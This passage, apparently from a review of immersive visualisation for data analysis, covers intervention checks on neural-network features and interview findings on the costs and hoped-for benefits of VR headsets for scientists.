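Edits like these can be very informative. Luger and colleagues noticed a head that connected "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word in a text about Zambia. They suspected that the head responds to a country that doesn't fit its surroundings. When they replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the connection's strength fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Trying every year in a fixed sentence showed that the head with three behaviours responds strongly only to years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that wasn't apparent from the examples or the PCA plot.

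**Intervene.** Finally, the analyst checks whether the network uses the difference. Let **u** be the direction from the average plain 7 to the average clump member, with length 1, and let c be the distance between those averages. Subtracting c × **u** from a member's activations makes it resemble a plain 7 in this one respect. The score for each digit then changes by

−c × (**w** · **u**),

where **w** is the list of weights into that digit's output unit. (If an activation falls below zero, the analyst should reset it to zero, which alters the result slightly.)

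Say c is 5, and **w** · **u** is −0.2 for the output for 7 and 0.1 for the output for 4. The score for 7 rises by 1.0 and the score for 4 falls by 0.5, so the odds of 7 against 4 grow by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. The crossbar had therefore been pushing the network towards 4. The analyst would drop the claim that the network uses the clump if all ten scores changed by the same amount, because the probabilities would stay the same. The analyst would also drop it if moving the same distance in the direction from one randomly chosen 7 to another usually had as large an effect.

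### The cost of putting on a headset

The 3D map was needed only at the start of that example. The checks involved writing code or examining images, so an analyst who found the clump in a headset would have had to take the headset off or type while wearing it.

O'Keeffe's participants saved about five seconds per question by using a headset. If putting one on, loading the data and taking it off again takes a minute, the analyst has to answer 12 such questions per session to make up for it. Staying in the headset to write code avoids this delay but means typing on a slow virtual keyboard. A headset with cameras that show the user's real desk and keyboard should make typing much faster.

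Between March and July 2025, Nafis and colleagues asked 20 scientists about such drawbacks. The scientists work with high-dimensional data in fields such as climate, medicine and finance. Fourteen listed Python among their main tools for analysis and plotting, and only one listed immersive software. They watched short clips of ten existing systems but didn't try any, and 13 had at most basic familiarity with immersive technology. Their answers are therefore good evidence of how they work now, but weaker evidence of how well they would work with a headset.

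They mainly hoped for better collaboration. They currently send each other screenshots, so a colleague can't rotate the data or inspect the data behind a point. Several wanted a shared space where everyone could select and annotate the same points, and one imagined "a Google doc for 3D data". They also wanted to run methods such as t-SNE without leaving the scene, and to record an analysis so others could replay it. Gou's replay experiment gives some support to recording analyses for replay, but the crime-puzzle study is less encouraging about live collaboration.

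The interviewees' fears were mostly practical. One said nobody in their field would use a system that took more than 10 seconds to set up. Others expected eyestrain and headaches, or trouble fitting a headset over glasses. They doubted they could select data precisely with their fingers or write equations, and one said that "programming and scripting is easiest on my laptop". Some already had to thin out their data before a desktop program could draw it, and expected a headset to handle even less. One worried that the experience would be so impressive it distracted people from the work.

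Immersive displays can also make collaboration harder. A shared session is less useful if half the team has no headset, and some medical researchers aren't allowed to upload their data to an outside service. Interviewees also worried that a collaborator might not be seeing the same thing they were.

Many of these complaints concern the gap between the picture and the code, and some interviewees suggested a Python library that opens an immersive view as easily as existing ones draw a flat plot. Embedding Atlas already works this way on an ordinary screen. It runs inside a notebook and returns the points a user selects as a table that the next line of code can use. A headset tool that did the same would let the analyst pick out the 30 odd 7s by hand and start on the null model immediately.
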